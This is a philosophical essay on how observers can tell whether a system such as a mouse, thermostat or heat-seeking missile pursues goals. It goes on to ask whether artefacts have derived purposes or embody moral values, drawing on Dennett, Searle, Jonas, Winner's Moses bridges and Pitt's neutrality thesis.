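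The observer next works out what pursuit of that outcome would look like. Real systems pursue goals with varying success, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success, and for each one they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is where the name comes from. Choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. MEG is then the predictive accuracy of the best of these models, minus the accuracy of pure guessing:

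MEG = average log probability under the best goal-seeking model − average log probability under guessing

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal-seeking model assigns these same probabilities, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it is no more likely to be an accident than always approaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

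They also prove that a system's score is zero for any outcome it cannot affect. A cockerel may crow before every sunrise, but its crowing doesn't affect the sun, so it isn't goal-directed towards the sunrise. Similarly, the missile in an empty sky cannot hit an aircraft that isn't there, so its score for hitting aircraft on that flight is zero, even though its sensor and fins work perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may only mean that evidence is lacking. The lamp test would provide that evidence for this missile.

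Another of their theorems bears on whether the missile's goal is to destroy the aircraft or something more immediate. If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high on goal-directedness for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. The missile's fins affect whether the aircraft is destroyed only by changing where the missile ends up relative to the aircraft. So the missile must be at least as goal-directed towards reaching that position as towards destroying the aircraft.

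MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that has to cross a small world from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell again, although the agent was now behaving perfectly, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when many kinds of behaviour would succeed. But the score stayed high when they used the method to search for the best-fitting goal. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, as though only those counted, so the best-fitting goal can be narrower than the one the designers set.

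MEG compares a goal with guessing, whereas the agent-or-device calculation compares it with a mechanical rule. A thermostat that always switches the right way would therefore get the maximum MEG score, and so would a marble in a bowl if we treated the direction it rolls as a decision. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour well, but a short rule might predict it just as well. Similar tests may still be useful for systems whose rules nobody can write down, such as the language model agents in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

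### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They start by arguing that we can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and behaviour that fits the original will often fit the longer version too. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop it being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. A tennis player who wins may have been trying to win, or to win by a certain margin.

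Levine describes a related problem. The same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world. If a delivery drone leaves a pizza on a motorway, an onlooker could equally suppose that it has a good goal and a bad map, or an accurate map and the goal of leaving pizzas in traffic. Similarly, when a missile hits a flare, its goal could be to hit aircraft, with the flare misidentified as one, or to hit sources of heat.

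Rajcic and Søgaard next object that the answer depends on the model the observer chooses, and MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. If the chosen outcome is the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because it can count as having the goal of doing exactly what it does. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change a great deal if the system is in different surroundings.

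Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that an observer must decide where a system begins and ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting, and that these choices are arbitrary. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

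MEG is harder to apply when several agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each able to see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's decision depends on its view of the other's reasoning, whereas the model behind MEG has one agent in an environment that does not reason about it. Game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

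Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals have no unique signature inside a system. The experiment is weak support for such a general claim, because sorting points into two groups is a doubtful example of pursuing a goal, and another way of reading the numbers might have worked.

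A defender can answer the point about fine detail by running more tests. If we want to know whether the mouse would take any cheese, we can offer it a different cheese. No test could distinguish between some descriptions, and Dennett accepts that in those cases there is no fact about which is right. But he writes that, although we are free to take up the intentional stance or not, the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

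To support this, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they miss a real pattern if they don't also see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. The argument works well for stockbrokers but is less helpful for a thermostat, which can only switch on and off.

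*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers objections about the choice of model by arguing that a formal measure makes the observer's interpretation explicit, because it gives a score relative to stated candidate goals. A car's speed is also relative, usually to the road, and a police officer can still measure it. Two people who agree on the model, the outcome and the surroundings should get the same score for the mouse. The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined their frames mathematically or settled how to choose between them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame, it belongs to the observer's perspective and not to the system.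 That goes too far if the system's behaviour still determines the score once someone has fixed the frame.

The difficulty of calculating what two mice will do is not evidence that they have no goals. In chess, there may be a best move that nobody can find. Rajcic and Søgaard don't claim otherwise. They think the difficulty shows that the model is inadequate, and they recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations. They also accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

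Describing a system as having goals can be useful even if it has none. Dennett reports that an electrician once explained how to protect a water pump from lightning by saying that lightning always wants the best way to the ground. The advice was useful, but few people would conclude that lightning has desires, because physics explains the same thing without them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing a system as an agent is useful, perhaps even indispensable, this is at least good evidence that it is one. The case for a real goal is stronger when the description is indispensable, in the sense that no other manageable description predicts as much.

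### Two short descriptions of the missile

A heat-seeking missile has another manageable description, "turn towards the heat". Suppose the missile takes ten readings, five with the heat on its left and five with the heat on its right, and turns towards the heat every time. Suppose also that it has four possible turns, and that "reach the heat" is the only one of four candidate goals that fits. Mg is 1/44, as before. If the observer has to learn a separate rule for each side, as in the gridworld, each set of five turns has a probability of 1/56, so Md is 1/3136 and P(agent) is about 0.99.

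But nobody who had seen inside the missile would learn its behaviour one side at a time. Suppose the observer instead lists "turn towards the heat" as one of four possible device rules, with the same allowance for mistakes as the goals have. Md then also comes to about 1/44, and P(agent) is one half. More readings of the same kind will never change this, since the rule and the goal predict the same turns. As with the thermostat, any preference between them has to come from how simple the observer thought each one was at the start.

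When the two descriptions give different predictions, the mechanical one is usually more accurate. Someone who thinks the missile's goal is to hit the aircraft will expect it to ignore a flare. "Reach the heat" is a better guess at the goal, but it doesn't predict how far the missile will lag behind a moving aircraft or whether it will overshoot. The mechanical rule predicts both once we know how strongly the missile corrects its course. The goal is also unnecessary by Bennett's condition, because one kind of signal always produces one kind of turn.

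A pilot who knows nothing about the sensor can still predict, from the thought "It's trying to hit me", that the missile will follow if she turns, which is what she most urgently needs to know. The goal is the simpler explanation for her and for anyone who would otherwise have to calculate the flight from physics. Tegmark's claim is right in that comparison, but it doesn't hold against a short description of the control mechanism. AlphaGo's policy network would have been a stronger example, because its mechanical description is enormous and its goal can be stated in four words. His warning about dangerous machines holds whether or not the missile has a goal, since a missile that turns towards the heat of an engine is no safer for the pilot than one that wants to hit her.

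## Whether the goal belongs to the missile or to its makers

A pilot chased by a missile doesn't need to know whose goal it is pursuing to predict where it will go, but the question matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the missile has in common with a person. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas raised it in 1953, in a critique of cybernetics. Rosenblueth and colleagues had compared a machine that overshoots its target with a patient whose hand shakes as he lifts a glass. Jonas replied that the machine misses "our goal", while the patient misses his own.

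Sabotage shows how the missile differs from the patient. Suppose someone in the factory secretly sets the missile's correction to k = 2.5, so that each turn overshoots by more than the last. When the missile swings off across the sky, the crew has failed and the saboteur has succeeded, and nothing in the missile makes one description truer than the other. When the patient spills his water, he has failed even if an onlooker enjoys the sight, and he would have failed even if nobody else cared whether he drank.

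Jonas described this as the difference between serving a purpose and having one. A missile can serve the purpose of destroying aircraft without having a purpose of its own, just as a shovel can serve the purpose of digging. The missile's purpose is a *derived purpose*, one that a thing has only because someone else gave it. A waiter who carries soup to a table both serves a purpose and has one, since he helps the diner eat and has his own reason for working, which may be to pay his rent.

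Jonas also accused "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) of bringing in the designer's purpose unannounced. The paper sets out to study behaviour by inputs and outputs alone, but if a machine swings further and further from side to side, an observer who keeps to this method sees only the swinging. To say that the machine *fails* to reach its target, the observer has to assume that it ought to reach it. The accusation is half right. An observer can tell from the way the missile turns its fins that it is homing on heat, without asking the engineers. But the observer can't tell from its behaviour that reaching the target would be a success, because that depends on what somebody wants.

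### Three kinds of thirst

John Searle, an American philosopher of mind and language, made a similar distinction, but with more categories, in his work on *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. The word covers more than intentions. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, though nobody intends anything by it. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, quotes three sentences about thirst that Searle used to explain his categories.

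If someone who has drunk nothing all day truthfully says that she is thirsty, she really wants water, and Searle calls the intentionality of her desire *intrinsic*. A gardener who says that his lawn is thirsty is using a harmless metaphor for the way it can absorb water. The lawn only behaves *as if* it wanted something. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use the words that way, so its intentionality is *derived*.

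Searle would presumably treat "the missile wants to hit the aircraft" as a metaphor, like the gardener's remark that the lawn is thirsty. The missile differs from the lawn because people built it to hit aircraft, and that purpose is as literal as the meaning of the French sentence. The missile may not really want anything, but it doesn't follow that its purpose is imaginary.

Searle argued that without the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything in the universe would count as mental, because everything obeys the laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a project. Jafarov considers this unfair to Dennett, who had already excluded objects such as a lectern. The harder dispute between Searle and Dennett concerned the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality.

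### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988) argued in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that human purposes are derived, just as machines' purposes are.

Dennett's example is the device that tests coins in an American drinks machine. When someone puts in a quarter, the device enters a certain physical state and accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight can produce the same state, and we then say the device has made a mistake. Dennett points out that it is a mistake only because of what the device's designers, builders, owners and users intend. Without those intentions, we could equally call the device a detector of quarters or slugs, and accepting a slug would not be a mistake.

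Now suppose the device ends up in Panama. Standard American machines cannot distinguish the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. In Panama, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter is the slug, though nothing inside the device has changed. According to Dennett, when its purpose changes depends on whether someone chose it for the new job. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder picked it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is right to accept the very first one. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, and the device acquires its new purpose only when someone sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

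This way of thinking also offers an answer to the puzzle about flares. Many animals have visual systems that respond to shapes with left-right symmetry. Dennett takes up the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's suggestion that, in nature, such shapes are mainly other animals seen face on. Responding to symmetry is therefore a fast and simple way to detect that something is looking at you, though it causes some false alarms. By the same reasoning, the missile's sensor is a simple detector of aircraft, and a flare is a false alarm. But we can say this only because we know what the designers wanted and why they settled for heat.

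Searle could accept all of this as a description of machines, but the next step is controversial. Dennett imagines a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and sleeps in a capsule until 2401. She builds a robot to protect the capsule, and it can find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots. She can't give it orders while she sleeps, so it has to work out its own secondary goals. Some of these may take a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. If artefacts can have only derived purposes, this robot's plans are no more its own than the coin detector's mistakes are.

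He argues that people are in the same position. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines, which natural selection has shaped in ways that preserve their genes. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists to serve the sleeper, then ours are derived too, because we exist to preserve our genes.

Dennett accepts the uncomfortable consequence that there may be no fact about exactly what a person means. In one of his examples, a tribe has a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas they have ever encountered is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, they are wrong if the word means methane and right if it means any gas in that chemical family. Dennett thinks nothing in their past or present behaviour settles which it means, and that there is nothing further to discover.

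### How far the reply reaches

Natural selection has no foresight or plans, as Dennett insists. He thinks it can still favour a design for one reason rather than another, since hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because of their rhythm. Jafarov answers that Dennett is using "derived" in two senses. People give an artefact its purpose by assigning it a task, much as they give words their meanings. Genes don't assign tasks, and our minds derive from them only in the sense of having evolved.

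Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, raises a difficulty from the philosophy of biology. If our purposes derive from natural selection, then selection must help to explain why we have them. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that selection only eliminates and never creates. Suppose a useful mutation appears in one animal but not in her brother. He dies young, while she survives and passes the trait on to her daughter. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when its effects accumulate over many generations. Nanay concludes that Dennett's reply therefore relies on a very controversial claim.

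Dennett's argument shows that a purpose can come from outside and still be real and one's own. A woman's appetite may have evolved because it kept her ancestors alive, but she is still the one who is hungry. So we cannot dismiss a machine's goal just by saying that somebody put it there. Even if Dennett is right about the biology, though, he has not shown that people and missiles are alike.

It doesn't follow that the missile has a purpose of its own. When an enemy captures a crate of missiles, their purpose changes as completely as the coin detector's did in Panama, and they keep only their tendency to turn towards heat. A captured soldier who is made to dig trenches also serves a new purpose, but he may still hope that the trenches flood. Dennett says that people can ignore the preservation of their genes and choose other aims, and his robot might desert its owner.

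Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was answering, took a middle position: people could in principle build an artefact that acquired what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The artefact would have to learn, so that its inner states came to have functions that no engineer had assigned. Dennett repeats Jerry Fodor's question about what marks the end of the learning period, when the new functions begin to count. The lack of a clear boundary is not decisive, since children become adults without one. Dennett's better objection is that if learning during one lifetime can give a state a function of its own, natural selection ought to be able to do the same over the lifetime of a species. Neither process applies to the missile, which learns nothing during its only flight.

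### How artefacts get their functions

Philosophers disagree about how people give an artefact such as the missile its purpose. The simplest theory is that the purpose comes from people's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes Neander's version, in which an artefact has a function as soon as someone selects it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. That person can be a user as well as a designer, so a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel a new function.

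Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, replace the single intention with a *use plan*, a series of considered actions, including the handling of objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. Filling a coffee pot with water and putting grounds in the filter belong to such a plan. A person is justified in saying that an object has a certain function, relative to a plan, under these conditions:

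- She believes that the object can do the thing in question, and that the plan reaches its goal partly for that reason.
- She can justify both beliefs.
- She has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

For a heat-seeking missile, the plan might tell the crew to identify an aircraft, wait until the sensor has found the engine, and fire.

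Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers hold that artefacts have a *dual nature*, so an adequate description has to mention both what an object is physically and what people intend to do with it. Intention alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that many inventors have tried to make a perpetual motion machine, but their efforts have not added a new kind of artefact to the world.

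Ruth Millikan defines a thing's *proper function* mainly by its history, as the effect that made earlier things of its kind worth copying. For new inventions, she adds derived proper functions, which come from the inventor's intention. Beth Preston does not use derived proper functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a culture reproduces its intentions along with its objects, so people can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only if they already have plates and potted plants. The plate's proper function is still to hold food. Preston calls catching the water a *system function*, meaning the part a thing plays in a larger arrangement.

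These theories come apart when something goes wrong or someone uses a thing in an unexpected way.

Suppose a missile leaves the factory with a broken wire, so its fins never move. On Neander's theory, it is defective because it can't do what its makers selected it to do. On Millikan's and Preston's, it is defective because the factory copied earlier missiles that hit aircraft, and this one can't. On the dual-nature view, what the missile does doesn't match what people intended, and a purely physical description of the wire would leave out that mismatch. For Houkes and Vermaas, the crew carries out the approved plan correctly and the plan doesn't work. Their theory runs into a problem once a technician finds the break, because nobody can then justifiably believe that this missile can follow heat. It therefore seems to lose its function just when we want to say that it fails to perform it.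 They could answer that the missile will fit the plan again once it is repaired, unlike a car that a crash has wrecked for good, which they suggest is no longer a car.

A failed prototype causes more trouble for the historical theories. If the first heat-seeking missile had flown into the sea, there would have been no earlier successes to give it a function. Preston must either accept that it had no function or bring back the designer's intention. Most people would say that the prototype failed at something, which favours theories that take its designers' intentions into account.

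If a household uses its screwdriver only to open paint tins, then on Neander's theory it has given the screwdriver a new function. But if only intentions matter, it is hard to explain why turning screws still seems to be the proper use. Houkes and Vermaas can explain this because turning screws is a socially recognised plan for using the tool, while opening tins is treated as improvisation. An object can also have two recognised plans, as aspirin does as a painkiller and a blood thinner. Millikan and Preston would say that turning screws is the proper function because it is the reason factories keep making screwdrivers. If everyone gave up screws and factories went on making screwdrivers for opening tins, the proper function would eventually change. The dual-nature view adds that a tool's function is limited by its physical structure, since a rubber screwdriver won't lift a lid whatever its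 owner intends.

**An unintended side effect.** Suppose the missile leaves a smoke trail that shows where its crew is hiding. The designers did not want this and no use plan relies on it, so the smoke has no function by either standard. Houkes and Vermaas exclude the noise and pollution of cars in the same way. Millikan's theory also excludes the smoke, because the factory didn't copy earlier missiles for their smoke. On Preston's account, however, the smoke can have a system function. If enemy lookouts regularly use the trails to find launchers, the smoke plays a part in their system of defence, though nobody made it for that.

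So a missile's function is only part of what it does, and people can give it that function without wanting all of its effects. None of these theories requires the missile to want anything. But the people who determine its purpose include the crew that fires it and the air force that keeps ordering more, as well as its makers.

### Reversing the missile's fins

An experimenter can change the effects of a machine's actions and see what adapts, rather than ask what people meant the machine to do. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider one. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that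 its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

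0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenters then make the floor so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times out of four, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese does better to set off to the left and slide to the right. The experimenters have to repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn this. If it then begins to set off to the left, its choice depended on where that choice led. If it keeps choosing right however often it fails, the test gives no reason to think that it was going right to get the cheese.

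The thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, as in Levine's example. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but that the thermostat by itself is not.

A missile can undergo the same treatment. Suppose that a mechanic connects the fins the wrong way round, so that a command to turn left turns the missile right. Each correction then adds to the error instead of reducing it:

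next error = (1 + k) × present error

With k = 0.5, an error of 16 degrees becomes 24, then 36, then 54. The sensor detects each increase, and the missile responds with a stronger command that steers it further from the heat. It fails, as the thermostat does. If the engineers had known about the fins, they would have reversed the commands as well.

This result is consistent with a homing missile's ability to correct errors, because the missile makes every correction under the same rule. That rule produces a different turn when an aircraft swerves, but it would have to change if the missile's fins worked in reverse, and the missile has no way of changing it. A human pilot whose controls were crossed would feel the aircraft going the wrong way and, given enough height, would learn to move the stick in the opposite direction.

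Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right for the missile. Its rule works because engineers worked out which commands would bring it closer to an aircraft, and they would have worked out others if the fins had been different. But if we include the makers, almost any artefact counts as goal-directed. If all soil turned to rock, toolmakers would stop producing ordinary shovels and make something else. We would learn from this that toolmakers are agents, but very little about shovels. Kenton and colleagues admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard the need to do so as an important insight.

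The test also doesn't settle Jonas's question. Engineers could build a missile that moves its fins slightly after launch, registers which way it turns, and reverses its commands if necessary. That missile would adapt to the crossed connection without help, but it would still serve the air force. The patient with the shaking hand passes the test easily, because he can ask for a straw if lifting the glass only spills the water.

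A newly hatched cuckoo is a harder case. Dennett describes how it tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its competitors for its adoptive parents' attention, though it surely has no idea why it does so. If an experimenter trained the parents to abandon any nest from which an egg had fallen, the chick would presumably keep pushing, and only natural selection, over many generations, could change the habit. By the adaptation test, the chick is in the same position as the thermostat, because the adapting happens in the process that produced it. But the chick would go hungry if the parents left, whereas a thermostat is not harmed when it chills a room.

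## The argument that artefacts carry no values

A thermostat is not harmed by chilling a room, and a missile is not harmed by missing an aircraft. But a missile can do great harm to people, and some philosophers think that an object designed for a bad purpose can itself be morally bad. Defenders of the neutrality thesis say that if a crew fires a missile or an engineer designs one for a wicked reason, the wickedness belongs to the crew or the engineer, not to the missile.

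### What the thesis rules out

"Technology is neutral" is too vague to argue about, and Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, sets out to make it precise. The word "technology" can refer to a process, such as altering genes, or to a whole system of machines, workers and organisations. The philosophical dispute is mostly about the moral values of artefacts such as hammers, bridges and guns. Heyndels also points out that most critics, and Joseph Pitt on the other side, treat neutrality as a claim about what is possible. In its strong form, the thesis is:

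Necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values.

The word "necessarily" makes the thesis easy to refute. A critic can agree that hammers are neutral and still refute it with a single artefact that embodies a moral value, even one that could exist but doesn't. For the same reason, examples of neutral artefacts do little to support the thesis. The mathematician Hannah Fry, whom Heyndels quotes, observes that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas, but this shows at most that GPS is neutral.

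Weaker versions of the neutrality claim could still hold even if some artefact were shown to embody a value. Heyndels describes one in which artefacts do embody values, but these always conflict and cancel each other out. He doubts that anyone could add them up. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) quotes a passage that mentions two more, by Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech who wrote the fullest defence of neutrality.

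| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No artefact could embody a moral value | One possible artefact that does |
| Cancelling | The values in an artefact always balance out | One artefact whose values don't balance |
| Too many values | So many people's values go into an artefact that the claim tells us nothing significant | A principled way of choosing among them |
| Unknown | We can't tell whether artefacts embody values, because we don't know what values look like | A reliable way of recognising one |

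Pitt says in the same passage that he has mainly been defending the version about too many values. A critic who refutes the strong thesis therefore still has to answer that version.

### Pitt's case for neutrality

Pitt set out his argument in 2014. He defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs", by a person or a group, that motivates action. Someone who values fairness, for example, prefers fair arrangements and tries to bring them about. Pitt recognises that it would be too easy to win by defining values as something artefacts can't have, so he proposes to look for them. Miller reconstructs the argument, and Heyndels adapts it to the strong thesis:

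1. If an artefact embodies moral values, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify moral values empirically from an artefact.
3. Therefore, artefacts do not embody moral values.

Pitt doesn't explicitly defend the requirement that values be identifiable, but it has some appeal. If someone claimed that one of two matching hammers contained cruelty, and no investigation could show which, we would have no reason to believe her.

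Pitt argues that nobody can identify the values in an artefact. His example is a road bridge that a planner is said to have built low to keep out buses and the people who rode in them. The blueprint gives numbers for the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks why the first should be a human value when the second is only a measurement. In the bridge itself he finds stone and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

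Those questions reflect a serious argument, even if they sound like a joke. Suppose two counties build low bridges from the same blueprint. One planner wants to keep poor bus passengers away, while the other can't afford a higher bridge. Both bridges have the same clearance and stop the same buses. If the first bridge contained prejudice, it is hard to see how the second could not. It seems more natural to say that one planner was prejudiced and the other was short of money.

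Pitt also argues that different people find different values in the same object. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and somebody else may think it has no place at a university. People can admire an F-16 fighter as a piece of engineering and hate what it is for. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to say that the object embodies one of these values rather than another.

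The same difficulty arises with the people who make an artefact, because values affect even their technical decisions. Miller gives the example of a cheap new method of casting concrete ceilings. How much evidence engineers demand before they call the method safe depends on how they weigh safety against cost. If that is enough to put values into a ceiling, then every product of a human decision contains values, and the critics' claim is not specific to technology.

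Pitt also had a practical motive. In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), he agrees that new technologies create new possibilities for action and new moral problems. But he thinks a democratic way of dealing with them is easier to achieve if we place the moral standards in the people who decide rather than in the technologies.

### The low bridges of Long Island

Pitt's bridge comes from a story about Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. The political theorist Langdon Winner made the story well known among people who study technology. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he reports that about two hundred bridges over the Long Island parkways are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and that buses were twelve feet tall.

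Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, argued that Moses deliberately had the parkway bridges built too low for buses, out of class bias and racial prejudice. White families with cars could drive to Moses's public park at Jones Beach, but poor and black people who depended on buses could not get there by the parkways. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner concluded that a design can have political consequences before anybody uses the object. Anyone who judged the bridges only by their use, which was to carry cars, would miss their other purpose.

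Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, went back to Caro's book and found that the story of Moses's intention rested on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner. Koppelman had noticed a low bridge while driving, measured the next one at eleven feet and concluded that Moses had built them all to keep buses out.

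Joerges offers a more ordinary explanation for the low bridges. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and lorries because planners thought of these roads as drives through long, narrow parks. He mentions only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, which bus operators won after a long dispute. Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, so there was little reason to pay for higher bridges. People could also reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist", like practically everyone in the East Coast establishment, and says there is proof that he did worse things.

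In the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper included the bridges among the "urban legends" of their field. Woolgar had objected in 1991 that Winner treated one effect of the bridges as settled when it was open to dispute.

Winner (2020) still defends the story in *The whale and the reactor*, arguing that people now widely recognise the evidence of segregation in Moses's public works, and that the bridges can prompt people to look for other cases "whatever one thinks" of them. By then he had changed the bridges' location in his account to the Long Island Expressway, which Joerges describes as a separate road alongside the parkways.

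The rule against buses weakens the story but doesn't disprove it. Moses may have welcomed a second barrier, since a government can repeal a rule far more easily than it can rebuild two hundred bridges. But there is little evidence that he thought this way.

The strong thesis is about what is possible, so an imaginary Moses would serve critics of neutrality as well as the real one. But if the story is false, they would lose their best-known evidence that somebody had actually built a prejudice into concrete and that it had worked for decades. Pitt would also gain some support. Koppelman believed he could discover Moses's motive by measuring a bridge, but if Joerges is right, he had measured a normal parkway bridge and misunderstood it.

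Some of Winner's other examples don't depend on anyone's motives. Mechanical tomato harvesters in California cost over $50,000 each, so only large farms could afford them. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody seems to have planned this, but Winner says the harvester embodies a social order that rewards some people and punishes others. A defender of moral neutrality can accept that the harvester had all these effects and still say that the injustice lies in how people distributed the gains and losses.

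### Miller's replies

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller assumes for the sake of argument that the Moses story is true. He rejects both of Pitt's premises, starting with the requirement that people be able to identify a value. High bars between the seats of a city bench prevent homeless people from lying down, though most passers-by may never wonder why they are there. Miller argues that values in technology are effective partly because people overlook them. An open ban on lying down would probably attract more opposition.

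He also imagines a blind woman who admires excellence in archery but can't recognise a good archer. Heyndels answers that she might recognise one by how the archer talks about the sport or how steadily she draws the bow. In any case, Pitt needs to claim only that somebody could identify the value. A programmer might learn from Twitter's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, even though someone who can't program won't. Heyndels is right, as the bench example shows, since we know what the bars do because people have investigated them.

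Miller has more success against the claim that nobody can identify values from artefacts. Designers sometimes record the values that guide their work, as when the team behind a computer-game environment that teaches girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity in its documents. Miller treats such documents as evidence of a value, not as its location. The evidence is fallible, since a team can list equity as a guiding value and still make a game that girls dislike.

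When there is no such document, Miller suggests looking for the justification of a feature. By his principle, we may say that an artefact embodies a value if:

- it has a function that is value-laden;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively;
- those features have no other reasonable justification.

Miller's gravest example comes from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. The furnaces there had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, so that they could burn bodies faster. They also did not keep the ashes of different people apart, as ordinary furnaces do, because there would be no mourners to receive them. It is hard to think of any reason for this design except to dispose of large numbers of murdered people.

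The principle is a useful rule of evidence, but it is stricter than Miller's other examples suggest. If Joerges is right, the Long Island bridges fail it, because the rule against buses and the cost of building higher are both reasonable justifications. The bars on a bench may fail it too, since they can help an elderly person stand up. The principle also applies only to functions that are already value-laden, so Pitt could ask how anyone identified the value in the function.

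Miller answers the stadium example by comparing values to money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars because people share a belief about it, and one person's disagreement doesn't change that. The building also limits what people can plausibly say about it, because a university that didn't care about football would not have built a huge stadium.

Costa and Andrade give a better answer by separating what an artefact is for from people's reasons for making or liking it. The president and the player value the stadium for different reasons but can agree that it is for football. This distinction gives a principled reason to ignore most of the values that worried Pitt. It doesn't give the stadium a moral value, but critics can accept that some buildings are neutral.

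Miller answers the charge that the claim is trivial by pointing out that artefacts last much longer than most decisions. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water pipes and cables. Their priorities still affect passengers who had no say in them. This is a good reason to take design decisions seriously, though a defender of neutrality could say that the subway preserves only the effects of those priorities, not the priorities themselves.

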